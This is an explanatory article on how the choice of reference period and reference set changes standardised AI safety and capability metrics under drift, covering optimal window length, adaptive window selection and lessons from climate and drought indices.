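# Choosing reference periods and reference sets for AI safety and capability metrics that drift

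## What a reference set is and how it changes a score

Many of the numbers that developers, auditors and governments use to track AI systems are comparisons. A chatbot's safety score may be its rate of harmful answers divided by the rate for rival chatbots. A capability score may be the share of prompts on which a grader preferred the model's answer to an older model's. Both are standardised metrics, meaning scores expressed relative to a reference, as a difference, ratio, z-score, percentile or win rate. The reference set is the data, tasks, models or people used for the comparison, and the reference period is the span of time that set comes from.

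The choice of reference period matters mainly because developers update their models, new users arrive with new requests, and rivals improve. Drift is the common name for change over time in the inputs, the system's behaviour, the grader or the reference itself. When drift occurs, two analysts with the same raw data can report opposite trends because they picked different references.

### Three ways to standardise a score

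A z-score is the distance between a result and the average of the reference set, in units of that set's spread:

z = (x − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

Here x is the raw score, and the standard deviation measures how widely the reference set's scores spread around their mean. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test where last year's models averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 5. Its z-score is +2. If this year's models average 72 with a standard deviation of 4, the same raw score gives a z-score of −0.5 against them. The spread matters as much as the mean. If last year's standard deviation had been 10, the same ten-point lead would have given a z-score of only +1. A percentile, the share of the reference set that falls below x, changes for the same reasons.

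For events that people count, such as harmful answers or crashes, the usual form is a ratio:

R = observed rate / reference rate

The violation rate, which is the share of a system's responses that break a stated safety standard, is often reported as a ratio to the reference set's rate. The ratio doesn't show how large the two rates are, since 0.6% against 0.4% and 60% against 40% both give 1.5. It is also sensitive to small changes when the reference rate is low. If a system breaks the standard in 6 of 1,000 responses and the systems in the reference set break it in 4 of 1,000, the ratio is 1.5. One fewer violation in the reference set, which could be due to chance, would raise the ratio to 2.0.

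A win rate dispenses with a scale of quality altogether. A grader sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one:

W = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Each v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and N is the number of prompts. Every comparison is against the same model, called the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of a single anchor to the smaller number of judgments it requires. Comparing all pairs among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a widely used test, takes 173,250 judgments from each grader, while comparing every model with one anchor takes 16,500. A win rate of 50% means only that a model is on par with the anchor, and switching to a stronger anchor can lower every model's win rate.

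Some leaderboards avoid the single anchor and fit a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each competitor a strength and uses the gap between two strengths to predict how often one beats the other. Only the gaps have meaning, so someone still has to choose a zero. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates language models from people's votes, sets the average of the models present at 1,000 points, so the pool of models becomes the reference set. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64% of the votes between them if their answers do not differ in style. If a pool of ten models gains an eleventh that is 440 points weaker than their average, the average falls by 40 points, and re-centring it at 1,000 raises each of the ten by 40 points even though no existing votes have changed.

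### What drifts

The mix of users' requests is the most visible source of change. Anthropic (2026) compared samples of conversations with its Claude.ai chatbot from November 2025 and February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some of the fall came from winter breaks in academic calendars, so part of it may reverse when term begins. A later report by Anthropic (2026) found that personal prompts also spike at weekends. That report used continuous sampling, while the earlier ones each used seven days of data, which is enough to cover a working week but far too little to cover a school year. Drift can also go in different directions in different products. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tracked two large collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and Bing Copilot. Information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of use in WildChat. Messages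 per conversation rose about one and a half times in Bing Copilot but fell slightly in WildChat.

A change in the mix of conversations can move a safety score on its own. Imagine a chatbot that always breaks its standard in 1.0% of personal conversations and 0.2% of coursework conversations. If 7% of all its conversations shifted from coursework to personal use, its overall violation rate would rise by about 0.06 percentage points. The chatbot would then look less safe when compared with a reference drawn from the earlier mix.

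Most monitoring aims to catch changes in the system's own behaviour, and the make-up of the reference matters here too. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a drop in the quality of answers on one topic. A monitor that compared each topic with its own earlier average detected the mild version of this drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, whether a strong grader checked 10, 20 or 30% of the answers.

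The grader can change too. Developers increasingly use one language model to score another, and they replace the scoring model when a newer version appears. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same set of machine-learning research proposals to successive versions of three such graders. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals an identical score. It had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad, which the mean shift of 0.45 standard deviations towards leniency would not have revealed. Scores can also become less reliable without a grader update. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed grader that loses its agreement with human evaluators because the cases it scores have changed.

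Reference sets lose and gain models over time. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had officially retired 47 models and had quietly cut traffic to almost nothing for 205. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) found that adding one fine-tuned model to a reference set of eleven could substantially shift the existing models' Bradley–Terry scores, but barely moved their scores under TrueSkill, another rating method.

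Human baselines can also shift, because the people willing to take part change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found in an earlier study that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower, on data from February to June 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). These were plausibly the developers who would have shown the largest gain. METR thinks their absence probably biases its estimate of the speed-up downwards, and it calls the new data an unreliable signal.

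### Four designs

Meteorologists have worked with drifting references for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes rules for "climate normals", the long-run averages against which forecasters call a month warm or dry. The 2017 edition of these rules describes a clear example of each of the four main designs (WMO, 2017).

A fixed reference stays the same once it is set. The agency keeps 1961 to 1990 as its fixed reference for long-term climate change. A fixed reference suits measuring how far something has moved since a given date, because every later reading has the same starting point. An AI developer does the same by freezing a set of prompts and the launch version's results on them. Li monitors the grader with a fixed set of answers that have permanent human labels, which the current grader rescores at regular intervals.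 The product cannot affect those old answers, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels widens, the grader has changed.

A rolling reference always covers the most recent stretch of data, so it suits the question "is this unusual now?". Its window is the number of past periods it includes. Weather services come close to this design by moving their 30-year window forward every ten years. Each move is a rebasing, which means replacing an old reference with a newer one and restating scores against it. Automated dashboards may roll forward with every new observation, which creates a risk of false alarms. Li tested what he describes as the industry's default check, which compares grader and human scores over a rolling window and runs a new significance test each time an observation arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. He attributes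 this to the repeated testing, since a test's 5% error rate no longer holds when someone repeats the test until it raises an alarm.

The full-record reference uses all the data ever collected, so it suits questions about how rare something is among everything seen so far. Australia's rainfall percentiles use data going back to 1900 because, in most climates, 30 years of data cannot give a stable estimate of the driest 5%. Severe AI incidents pose a similar problem because a single quarter may contain one or none.

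When a new measure replaces an old one, linking uses the items or models that different reference sets share to put their scores on one scale, so that results from before and after the change can be compared. WMO gives the example of a small-town weather station that closes in 1995 and is replaced by one at a nearby airport. A period in which both stations record the same weather shows how far to adjust one series to match the other. For AI tests, models that have taken both the old test and the new one provide this overlap. Chatbot Arena links models through a chain of shared opponents, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that ratings become unreliable if that chain breaks into separate groups.

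More overlap between old and new measurements can't remove every error in linking them. Many older weather stations estimated wind by eye on the Beaufort scale, and WMO considers those records very hard to merge with instrument readings. Zhang and Yang found the same difficulty with AI graders that score proposals. A single conversion from old scores to new works if the new version of the grader is uniformly more lenient, but not if it ranks the proposals in a different order, because two proposals with the same old score can then get different new ones. In their data, a single conversion corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals.

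### One system, two readings

Suppose a system's violation rate falls until the third quarter of a year and stays flat in the fourth, while comparable models keep improving.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's violation rate | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Comparable models' violation rate | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Ratio to the system's own first quarter | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
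| Ratio to comparable models in the same quarter | 1.0 | 1.14 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

By the fourth quarter, the system's score has improved from 1.0 to 0.6 relative to its own first quarter but worsened from 1.0 to 1.5 relative to its current peers. A developer could advertise a 40% cut in violations while a critic complains that the violation rate is 50% higher than competitors', and both would be correct, because they divide the same rate by different references. The same fourth-quarter rate scores 1.0 against the previous quarter and 0.75 against the average of the three earlier quarters.

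The peer reading can mislead, though, because a peer group's average can improve without any of its members improving. Suppose the third-quarter average of 0.5% came from four models with rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8%. Retiring the worst of them lowers the average to 0.4% and raises the system's ratio from 1.2 to 1.5, although no model's behaviour has changed.

Neither ratio shows whether 0.6% is acceptable, because someone first has to decide what rate to tolerate. The system would pass a limit of 1% even though it trails its peers, and fail a limit of 0.5% despite its progress. Climate policy also treats the acceptable limit as a separate question. When the newest normals, for 1991 to 2020, came into use, Nina Kirchner and Alasdair Skelton reminded colleagues in a notice from Stockholm University that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees refers to the years 1850 to 1900, not to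 any of the normals. A winter can therefore be cooler than the current normal while the climate is still approaching the limit.

### What is typical and what is wanted

A reference may describe what is typical or prescribe what is wanted, and the two are easy to confuse because they can share a format. Paediatricians in the United States have growth charts of both kinds. *Comparing Growth Chart Methodologies*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains that the CDC charts record how American children grew from 1963 to 1994, without implying that this growth was healthy. The World Health Organization (WHO) charts show how young children should grow in good conditions. WHO researchers therefore excluded, among others, children whose mothers smoked and children breastfed for less than a year. In the American data for the youngest children, only half had ever been breastfed.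 An older CDC page calls the American charts "descriptive" and the WHO charts "prescriptive".

Both kinds of chart give percentiles and z-scores, but the same percentile doesn't mean the same thing on each. American practice traditionally treated the lowest and highest 5% as extreme. CDC's *Assessing Growth Using the WHO Growth Charts* recommends more extreme cut-offs for the international charts, because nearly all children in a healthy reference population should be healthy, including many of the small ones.

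An average of rival AI models is a descriptive reference, and a written limit on violations is a prescriptive one. Problems arise when a descriptive reference is used as a prescriptive one, as can happen when a safety grade is set against other models. A model in the middle of the field keeps its grade if all the models get worse together. It can also lose its grade because the field improves, even if its own behaviour stays well within any limit a regulator would write. Prescriptive references also change, but only when someone revises the standard, and readers can ask that person for the reason.

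### Currency against stability

WMO observes that in a stable climate, one reference period could serve both as a benchmark for change and as a guide to the weather people should expect. When the climate has a steady trend, one period no longer serves both purposes well. The years 1981 to 2010 were a much better guide to conditions in 2017 than 1961 to 1990, but each update to the reference period risks turning an "above average" year into a "below average" one, even though the weather that year was the same. WMO has therefore been collecting normals for 1991 to 2020 while retaining 1961 to 1990 for assessing long-term change.

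The same trade-off applies to AI metrics. An old or long reference gives steady numbers that people can compare from year to year, but the users, rivals and graders behind it may no longer exist. A recent reference matches present conditions but uses less data, so it varies more by chance. It can also hide slow change. If a system gets slightly worse each quarter and is only compared with the previous quarter, no single comparison looks alarming. How much past data to include depends on how fast conditions drift and how noisy each measurement is. In simple cases, statisticians can calculate the best amount exactly.

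## How much past data to use: the theory of window length

When a metric drifts at a steady pace, a short calculation finds the window with the smallest total error from chance and outdated data.

### Noise against stale data

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate a system's current violation rate and grades B conversations a week. Each conversation's result has variance σ², and the true rate drifts by Δ a week. The auditor averages the results from the latest k weeks, including the current one.

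The average covers Bk conversations, so its variance from chance is σ²/(Bk). The weeks in it are between 0 and k − 1 weeks old. Their mean age is (k − 1)/2, so the average lags behind the current rate by Δ(k − 1)/2. Statisticians call such a systematic error a bias. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

E(k) = σ²/(Bk) + Δ²(k − 1)²/4

The first term shrinks as k grows, and the second term grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives k²(k − 1) = 2σ²/(BΔ²). If k − 1 is close to k, the best window is roughly

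k* ≈ (2σ²/(BΔ²))^(1/3)

For an event that either happens or doesn't, σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the event's rate. A violation rate of 0.5% gives σ² ≈ 0.005, and a drift of 0.02 percentage points a week means Δ = 0.0002. The formula then gives a window of about 3 weeks with 10,000 graded conversations a week, and about 8 weeks with 500. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of E(k), for several windows.

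| Window | Typical error with 10,000 conversations a week | Typical error with 500 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.07 points | 0.32 points |
| 3 weeks | 0.05 points | 0.18 points |
| 8 weeks | 0.07 points | 0.13 points |
| 20 weeks | 0.19 points | 0.20 points |

Small mistakes in window length add little error, but large ones waste data. With 10,000 conversations a week, a 4-week window is almost as accurate as a 3-week one. With a 20-week window, the auditor who grades twenty times as many conversations gets nearly the same error as the other, because almost all of the error comes from the old weeks.

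The cube root also means that an auditor needs eight times as many conversations to halve the error under steady drift, because they must also halve the window. Without drift, four times as many would be enough.

Fitting a straight line to the weekly rates can sometimes work better than averaging them. *Planned Restlessness* (2026), which studies repeated decisions with delayed feedback, points out that local averaging keeps its bias even when the drift has a stable direction. Using the fitted line's final value removes that bias, but this estimate has about four times the variance of an average over the same weeks. With 500 conversations a week, a line through 8 weeks has a typical error of 0.20 points, against 0.13 for the average. The line needs about 20 weeks to match that 0.13, and only if the drift has kept the same pace throughout.

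### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

The formula requires Δ, which an auditor rarely knows. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents a way to choose the window from the data alone. The metric can change by any amount in any period, and the number of samples can vary too.

They begin with a bound on the error of a window of k periods. With probability at least 1 − δ,

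|window average − current mean| ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k)

Here φ(k) is the largest difference between the current mean and the mean of any period in the window, so it limits the bias. The other term is an allowance for chance:

ψ(k) = s√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 2M log(2/δ)/(3n)

In this expression, n is the number of samples in the window, s² is their average variance, and M is the range of values a sample can take. An auditor can compute an estimate of ψ, written ψ̂, by replacing s² with the observed variance and making the second term about four times as large. The bias is harder to estimate because it depends on the current mean, which is unknown.

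The solution is to compare each window with every shorter one. If the metric has been stable, a 26-week average and an 8-week average should agree to within their combined allowances for chance. Any disagreement beyond that suggests drift. The estimate of the bias, written φ̂, is therefore

φ̂(k) = the largest value, over all i ≤ k, of |averageₖ − averageᵢ| − ψ̂(k) − ψ̂(i)

with zero in place of a negative result. The method then picks the window with the smallest φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k). Here is an invented example with three candidate windows:

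| Window | Average violation rate | Allowance for chance, ψ̂ | Estimated bias, φ̂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.60% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 8 weeks | 0.45% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 26 weeks | 0.30% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The 8-week average differs from the 1-week average by 0.15 points. Chance could explain 0.14 of that, which leaves an estimated bias of 0.01. The 26-week average differs from the 1-week average by 0.30 points, and chance could explain only 0.12 of that, so the method selects the 8-week window.

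Han and colleagues prove that this choice is close to the best possible. With high probability, the error is at most three times the smallest value of φ(k) + ψ̂(k) over all windows. If the metric moves by at most Δ per period and each period has one sample, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), as in the formula above. The method achieves the same order of error as that window without knowing Δ. If the metric was stable for the last K periods but very different before, the method does about as well as someone who knew K.

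The guarantee is weak for rare events, though. For the auditor with 500 conversations a week and δ = 0.1, the estimated allowance for an 8-week window is 0.47 percentage points. This is almost as large as the violation rate, so the method would miss important drift and choose windows that are too long. Han and colleagues set M to zero in their experiments, which removes the second part of the allowance and would reduce it here to 0.27 points. This makes the method react faster to drift, but their proof doesn't cover that setting.

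The same method can compare two models if the analyst enters the difference between their errors on the same cases. The right window then depends on whether the gap between the models drifts. If users' requests become riskier and both models' violation rates rise together, the gap can stay constant. A window far too long for estimating either model's own rate may then be fine for comparing them. For more than two models, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament of these comparisons.

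They tested the tournament on two real datasets. With 118,883 machine-learning preprints from 200 weeks, they estimated what share of each week's papers concerned deep learning. With 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, they predicted prices. In each case, they used held-out data to choose among the same predictors, once with the tournament and once with each of five fixed windows.

| Window of held-out data | Preprints: excess squared error × 1,000 | Dubai prices: squared error |
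|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods (all the data) | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method did not have the lowest error on either dataset. On the preprints, its error was about 40% higher than the best fixed window's. But the share of deep-learning papers changed slowly and Dubai prices changed abruptly, so a 64-period window was the best choice for the preprints and among the worst for Dubai prices. The adaptive method avoided large errors on both, which is useful when you don't know in advance how a metric will drift.

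### Percentiles, and a method without a window

Many standardised metrics are percentiles, and an average can stay the same while the extremes change. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) adapts the method to percentiles. It measures bias by comparing the share of results below each score in two distributions and taking the largest difference. To estimate this bias, the method takes the 90th percentile of a long window and checks whether about 90% of the results in each shorter window fall below it.

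A simulation of 1,000 periods, with one to nine samples in each, tested intervals meant to contain 90% of new results. When nothing drifted, the adaptive method missed the 90% target by 0.5 percentage points on average, the same as a full-record reference. When the mean fluctuated strongly, the adaptive method missed by 3.3 points, the full-record reference by 7.2, and the best fixed window, of 64 periods, by 2.8. Using only the latest period was worst in both cases, missing by 15.3 points.

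Extreme percentiles require more data than averages do. If a forecaster estimates the cutoff for the driest 5% of years from n years of records, the true share of years below that cutoff has a standard error of about √(0.05 × 0.95/n). With 30 years of records, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, when the target is only 5%. Quadrupling the record to 120 years only reduces it to about 2 points.

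Another approach avoids choosing a window at all. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use wavelets, which split a series into changes at different time scales. With the simplest kind, called Haar wavelets, the current week's value in an 8-week series is the sum of four parts:

8-week average + (4-week average − 8-week average) + (2-week average − 4-week average) + (current week − 2-week average)

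The method sets to zero any change small enough to be noise, shrinks the others and adds the parts up again. If only the first change is kept, the result is close to the 4-week average. If none is kept, the result is the 8-week average. Smoother wavelets can also follow curved trends, which a plain average flattens.

The results depend on the shape of the drift. On a simulated oscillating signal with little noise, the smoother wavelets had a mean squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.38 for the adaptive window of Han, Huang and Wang. On a signal that jumped between 0 and 1 under heavy noise, the adaptive window had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.29 for Haar wavelets and 0.31 for the smoother wavelets. On the Dubai prices, Haar wavelets had the lowest error when 1% of the data was available for choosing a predictor, and the adaptive window had the lowest error when 5% was available.

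Baby and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to choose the type of wavelet for a given task. The lack of an explicit window is a further drawback for a published metric, because the publisher cannot tell readers which months the reference covers.

### When samples are related, late or seasonal

The calculation assumed that graded conversations are independent, but conversations with the same user tend to resemble each other. Suppose 500 graded conversations come from 100 users with five each, and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the weekly rate then doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2), and the best window grows from 8 weeks to about 10. Grading one conversation from each of 500 users would avoid the problem.

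Results can also be correlated over time. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, calculates the best window when forecast errors are correlated with recent ones. If the correlation fades quickly and the drift is gradual, the best window is proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record. This is equivalent to the earlier formula, because he defines drift over the full record, which makes the drift per period proportional to 1/T. If the correlation fades slowly, the exponent is larger. An exponent of 4/5 gives a window of about 250 out of 1,000 observations instead of 100, before any adjustment for the particular series. He also writes that strong clustering of volatility makes the best window smaller, but his formula implies that it makes the window larger, as in the example of the users.

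A recent window gave better intervals than the full record in 86% of comparisons on six real series and 93 from a forecasting competition. The evidence for the exact exponent is weaker. Halkiewicz estimates it at 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.81, which includes 2/3 but also 1/2 and 4/5.

Labels may also arrive late, for example if human reviewers take a month to grade a sample. If the newest graded week is g weeks old, the mean age of the data rises to g + (k − 1)/2. With 500 conversations a week and a 4-week delay, the best window falls from 8 weeks to 6 and the typical error rises from 0.13 to 0.18 points. Grading more conversations cannot remove the 0.08 points of drift that build up during the delay. *Planned Restlessness* derives a similar bound for delayed feedback, in which the bias includes all change between the oldest data in the window and the present.

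Seasonal change calls for longer windows. If coursework requests disappear every winter, a short window will make the holiday look like a trend. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) studies how to tell which option is better on average when results rise and fall in cycles. To keep the cycle from reversing the comparison, the window must be longer than bP/(2m), where P is the length of the cycle, b its amplitude and m the average difference between the options. The window must therefore cover more than half a cycle if the amplitude equals the difference, and more than two cycles (two years for a school calendar) if the amplitude is four times the difference. The paper's method can find a suitable length even when P is unknown by trying windows that double in size, but the longest must cover the whole cycle.

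### Sudden jumps

A model update can change a violation rate suddenly. Data from before the update then misstates the current rate, however gradual the earlier drift was, so the best window usually starts at the jump. Developers know when they updated the model and can start a new window on that date, but they are less likely to know when users changed their habits.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) uses a method that looks for such jumps. It picks the longest window whose estimate still fits the recent data. It sets the limit on misfit by repeatedly resampling the data from each shorter window and recording how much the fit varies by chance. When observations are related, it resamples whole blocks so that neighbouring observations stay together.

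In their example, the level jumps exactly halfway through 500 observations. The average of all 500 therefore differs from the new level by half the jump. If the square of that difference exceeds the chance threshold, the method discards the older 250 observations. Li and colleagues prove that when a jump is large relative to this threshold, the probability of rejecting a window that extends back well before the jump approaches 1 as data accumulate.

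In one simulation, the mean doubled from 1 to 2 halfway through 2,000 observations, and the task was to forecast the level that only 5% of results would exceed. The full-record reference had the lowest variance of all the methods, 0.0013, and the highest mean squared error, 0.125. A fixed window of 250 observations had an error of 0.028, and the adaptive method had 0.019. This test favours a method designed to find jumps, and the paper reports that the adaptive method does not perform best in every scenario.

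Short bursts are harder to catch. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) studies how to check whether an updated model is worse than the old one with as few labels as possible. It compares a confidence interval that uses all data with one that restarts every 2,000 observations. Under smooth drift, restarting reduced the share of intervals that missed the true value from 6.3% to 0.01%. Under bursts, the share fell from 15.6% to 6.5%, still above the intended 5%, because some bursts were shorter than the window. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interval without restarts, which came with no guarantee when the true value changes. The paper recommends using both, the interval without restarts to judge the update on average traffic and the restarting one to raise alarms about current conditions.

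### Noise in the reference enters the score

Estimating one current value, the aim so far, involves one source of error, but a standardised metric has two because its reference is also an estimate. A z-score against the average of four models has a standard error of 0.5 from that average alone, even if the analyst knows the spread exactly.

For ratios of rare events, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor counts x violations now and y in the reference. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance about equal to their mean, so the logarithm of x has a variance of about 1/x. The two counts are independent, so their variances add:

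variance of log R ≈ 1/x + 1/y

With 20 events in each window, the log ratio has a variance of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.32. If the observed ratio is 1, the 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 1.86, so the auditor can't rule out that the system has become almost twice as bad or almost twice as good. This case is realistic, since 500 conversations a week at a violation rate of 0.5% produce 20 violations in 8 weeks. With 10,000 conversations a week, 3 weeks produce 150 violations, and two such counts give an interval from 0.80 to 1.25.

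A longer reference helps up to a point. With 20 current events and 200 in the reference, the interval is 0.63–1.58. A reference with no error would only narrow it to 0.65–1.55. To narrow it further, the auditor needs more current data. The approximation is poor when counts are very low and fails if either count is zero.

Error in the reference does less harm when an auditor is measuring a trend. If the auditor divides this quarter's rate and last quarter's rate by the same fixed reference, any error in it changes both ratios by the same proportion and cancels when they are compared. If each quarter has its own reference, both references add noise. With 20 events in every count, the variance of the change in the log ratio is 0.1 with a shared reference and 0.2 with separate ones. A small fixed reference can therefore give an unreliable level but still show the direction of change as well as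 a large one would.

### How a rolling reference can hide steady drift

The window that best estimates the current value can be a poor reference for detecting change. Suppose a metric starts at x₀ and rises by Δ every period, so that its value in period t is x₀ + Δt. A monitor compares each new value with the average of the previous k periods. Those periods were lower than the current one by Δ, 2Δ and so on up to kΔ, so the gap between the current value and their average is

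Δ(1 + 2 + … + k)/k = Δ(k + 1)/2

The gap does not depend on the period t, so it is the same in the first year and the tenth. An alarm set above Δ(k + 1)/2 therefore never triggers, however far the metric drifts. If the metric grows by a constant percentage, the same is true of its ratio to the reference value.

If the violation rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a week, it always exceeds an 8-week rolling reference by 0.09 points. An alarm set at 0.10 points would not sound all year, even though the rate triples to more than 1.5%. With a fixed reference of 0.5%, the same alarm would sound in the sixth week. With a full-record reference, it would sound after 11 weeks, because the average rises at half the speed of the metric.

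Real measurements also vary by chance, so an alarm will sometimes sound anyway. But drift contributes the same 0.09 points to the gap every week, however far the rate has moved in total. With 500 conversations a week, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 0.33 points at the starting rate, so the drift is hard to notice.

Whether a rolling reference detects steady drift therefore depends on how fast the metric is moving, regardless of how far it has already moved. An alarm at level c catches steady drift only if it is faster than 2c/(k + 1) per period. A longer window lowers that limit, as does a pause between the reference and the present. If the 8-week reference ended a year ago, the gap in the example would be 1.13 points instead of 0.09, and the comparison would also match the season. Slower drift could still go undetected, because the gap stays constant even with a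 pause. The gap keeps growing only if the reference is fixed or falls steadily further behind the metric, as the full-record average does.

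## What other fields found when they changed the reference

Drought researchers have rainfall records covering a century or more and have long disagreed about how much of the data to use. Their studies therefore test on real data whether a longer reference period makes a score more accurate.

### How rainfall becomes a drought score

The Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI) measures how unusual recent rainfall is for the place and time of year. *Drought Assessment in a Changing Climate* (Lisonbee, Nielsen-Gammon and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on reference periods, reports that an international workshop in 2009 recommended the SPI to weather services worldwide. The index needs only rainfall totals, which most countries already exchange.

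To compute the SPI, a forecaster adds up the rain that fell over a chosen stretch, usually between one month and two years. The same stretch in each year of the reference period gives one total per year, and the forecaster fits a probability distribution to these totals. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, because rainfall can't be negative and a few very wet years stretch the upper end. The fitted curve gives F(x), the share of years expected to have x millimetres of rain or less. The last step finds the point on a normal distribution with the same share below it:

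SPI = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose 20 mm of rain fell in the past 30 days, while the reference years averaged 80 mm over the same dates. With a typical amount of skew (a gamma shape parameter of 2.5), 6.0% of years on the fitted curve fall at or below 20 mm, which gives an SPI of −1.55. An ordinary z-score would be −1.19, because it ignores the skew. If the reference years had averaged 60 mm, the share would be 10.7% and the SPI would be −1.24.

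This difference can change the official label. The US Drought Monitor is a weekly map that experts compile from the SPI and many other indicators. Stagge, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Expected annual minima from an idealized moving-average drought index*, give its SPI thresholds as −0.8 for moderate drought, −1.3 for severe, −1.5 for extreme and −2 for exceptional. On that scale, the same 20 mm is an extreme drought against the wetter reference and a moderate one against the drier. (Lisonbee and colleagues' review puts the threshold for extreme drought at −1.6, which would make the wetter-reference reading severe.)

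SPI scores are defined to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the reference period, so about 6.7% of days in that period score −1.5 or lower, however dry the climate is. If the reference keeps moving with the climate, the frequency of "extreme drought" keeps returning towards that figure.

The 6.7% is the chance for a single monthly score, though it is also easy to misread as the chance of such a drought in a given year. If monthly scores were independent, 56.4% of years would contain at least one score that low. But successive scores share much of the same rainfall, so Stagge and colleagues simulated ten million years to find the correct yearly chances. Fewer years crossed a given threshold when each score covered a longer period of rainfall.

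### Why climate normals cover 30 years

Climate normals cover 30 years partly because, according to WMO, only 30 years of data were available for summarising when that length became the standard. WMO's predecessor set the first official period, 1901 to 1930, in 1935. Meteorologists at the time believed that climate was essentially constant over long periods, so they expected any long average to settle near the same value.

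Until 2015, the World Meteorological Organization's official reference periods for climate did not overlap, so 1961–1990 would have stayed in force until the data for 2020 were complete. Some weather services updated sooner, and PreventionWeb, a news site on disaster risk, reported that their different baselines led to inconsistent comparisons. The organization's members then agreed to the current system, which updates the reference period every ten years and keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed benchmark.

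WMO's *Recueil par l'OMM des normales climatologiques standard pour la période 1991-2020* (2021), a circular to national weather services, points out that someone planning energy supply for 2023 to 2025 would probably get a wrong answer from the 1961–1990 normals and a much better one from the 1991–2020 normals. WMO still intends to keep the 1961–1990 benchmark permanently unless there are compelling scientific reasons to change it. It also advises services to name the reference period on every product and to publish the date each product switched.

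The best reference period can be shorter or longer than 30 years, depending on its purpose. Lisonbee and colleagues collected research which found that 10 years worked best for temperature, 15 for rainfall and 50 for Atlantic hurricane seasons. The theory of window length predicts such differences.

Drought researchers mostly did not adopt the 30-year rule. Every major drought index introduced before 1990 used the full record. In the papers that Lisonbee and colleagues examined, researchers calculated the Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI) 54 times with a reference period of 60 years or more and 29 times with a 30-year period. They usually justified the longer periods by the amount of data needed to study extremes.

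### Full records against recent ones in the United States

In 2022, Hoylman, Bocinsky and Jencso, of the Montana Climate Office, tested whether a longer record makes the Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI) more accurate. They first simulated rainfall in a climate that never changed. The median error of the SPI fell from 0.16 with 30 years of data to 0.11 with 60 and 0.08 with 90, consistent with the traditional advice to use longer records.

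They then changed the simulated climate in the same way that the climate appeared to have changed at 11 real weather stations. At Clemson University in South Carolina, the median error was 0.18 with 30 years of data but 0.49 with 90. An error that large can cause a moderate drought to be classified as extreme. The best length differed between stations. It was below 30 years in Spokane, Washington, and above 30 in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

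This simulation probably exaggerates the harm that old data does. To reproduce the changing climate, the researchers fitted a distribution to each successive 30-year period of real rainfall and treated each fit as the true distribution. These fits would differ by chance even in a stable climate, so some of the simulated drift is noise.

The second part of the study used real rainfall from 1,934 stations. For every summer day from 1991 to 2020, the researchers computed the SPI once against at least 70 years of data and once against the latest 30 years. In the Southwest and Southeast, the long reference tended to make conditions look drier than the recent one did. In the Pacific Northwest and the Midwest, which have become wetter, the long reference made droughts look milder.

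The difference was most widespread in extreme conditions. When the 30-day SPI based on the long reference was below −2, it indicated drier conditions than the SPI based on the recent reference at 65.1% of stations. When it was above 2, it indicated wetter conditions at 93.5% of stations.

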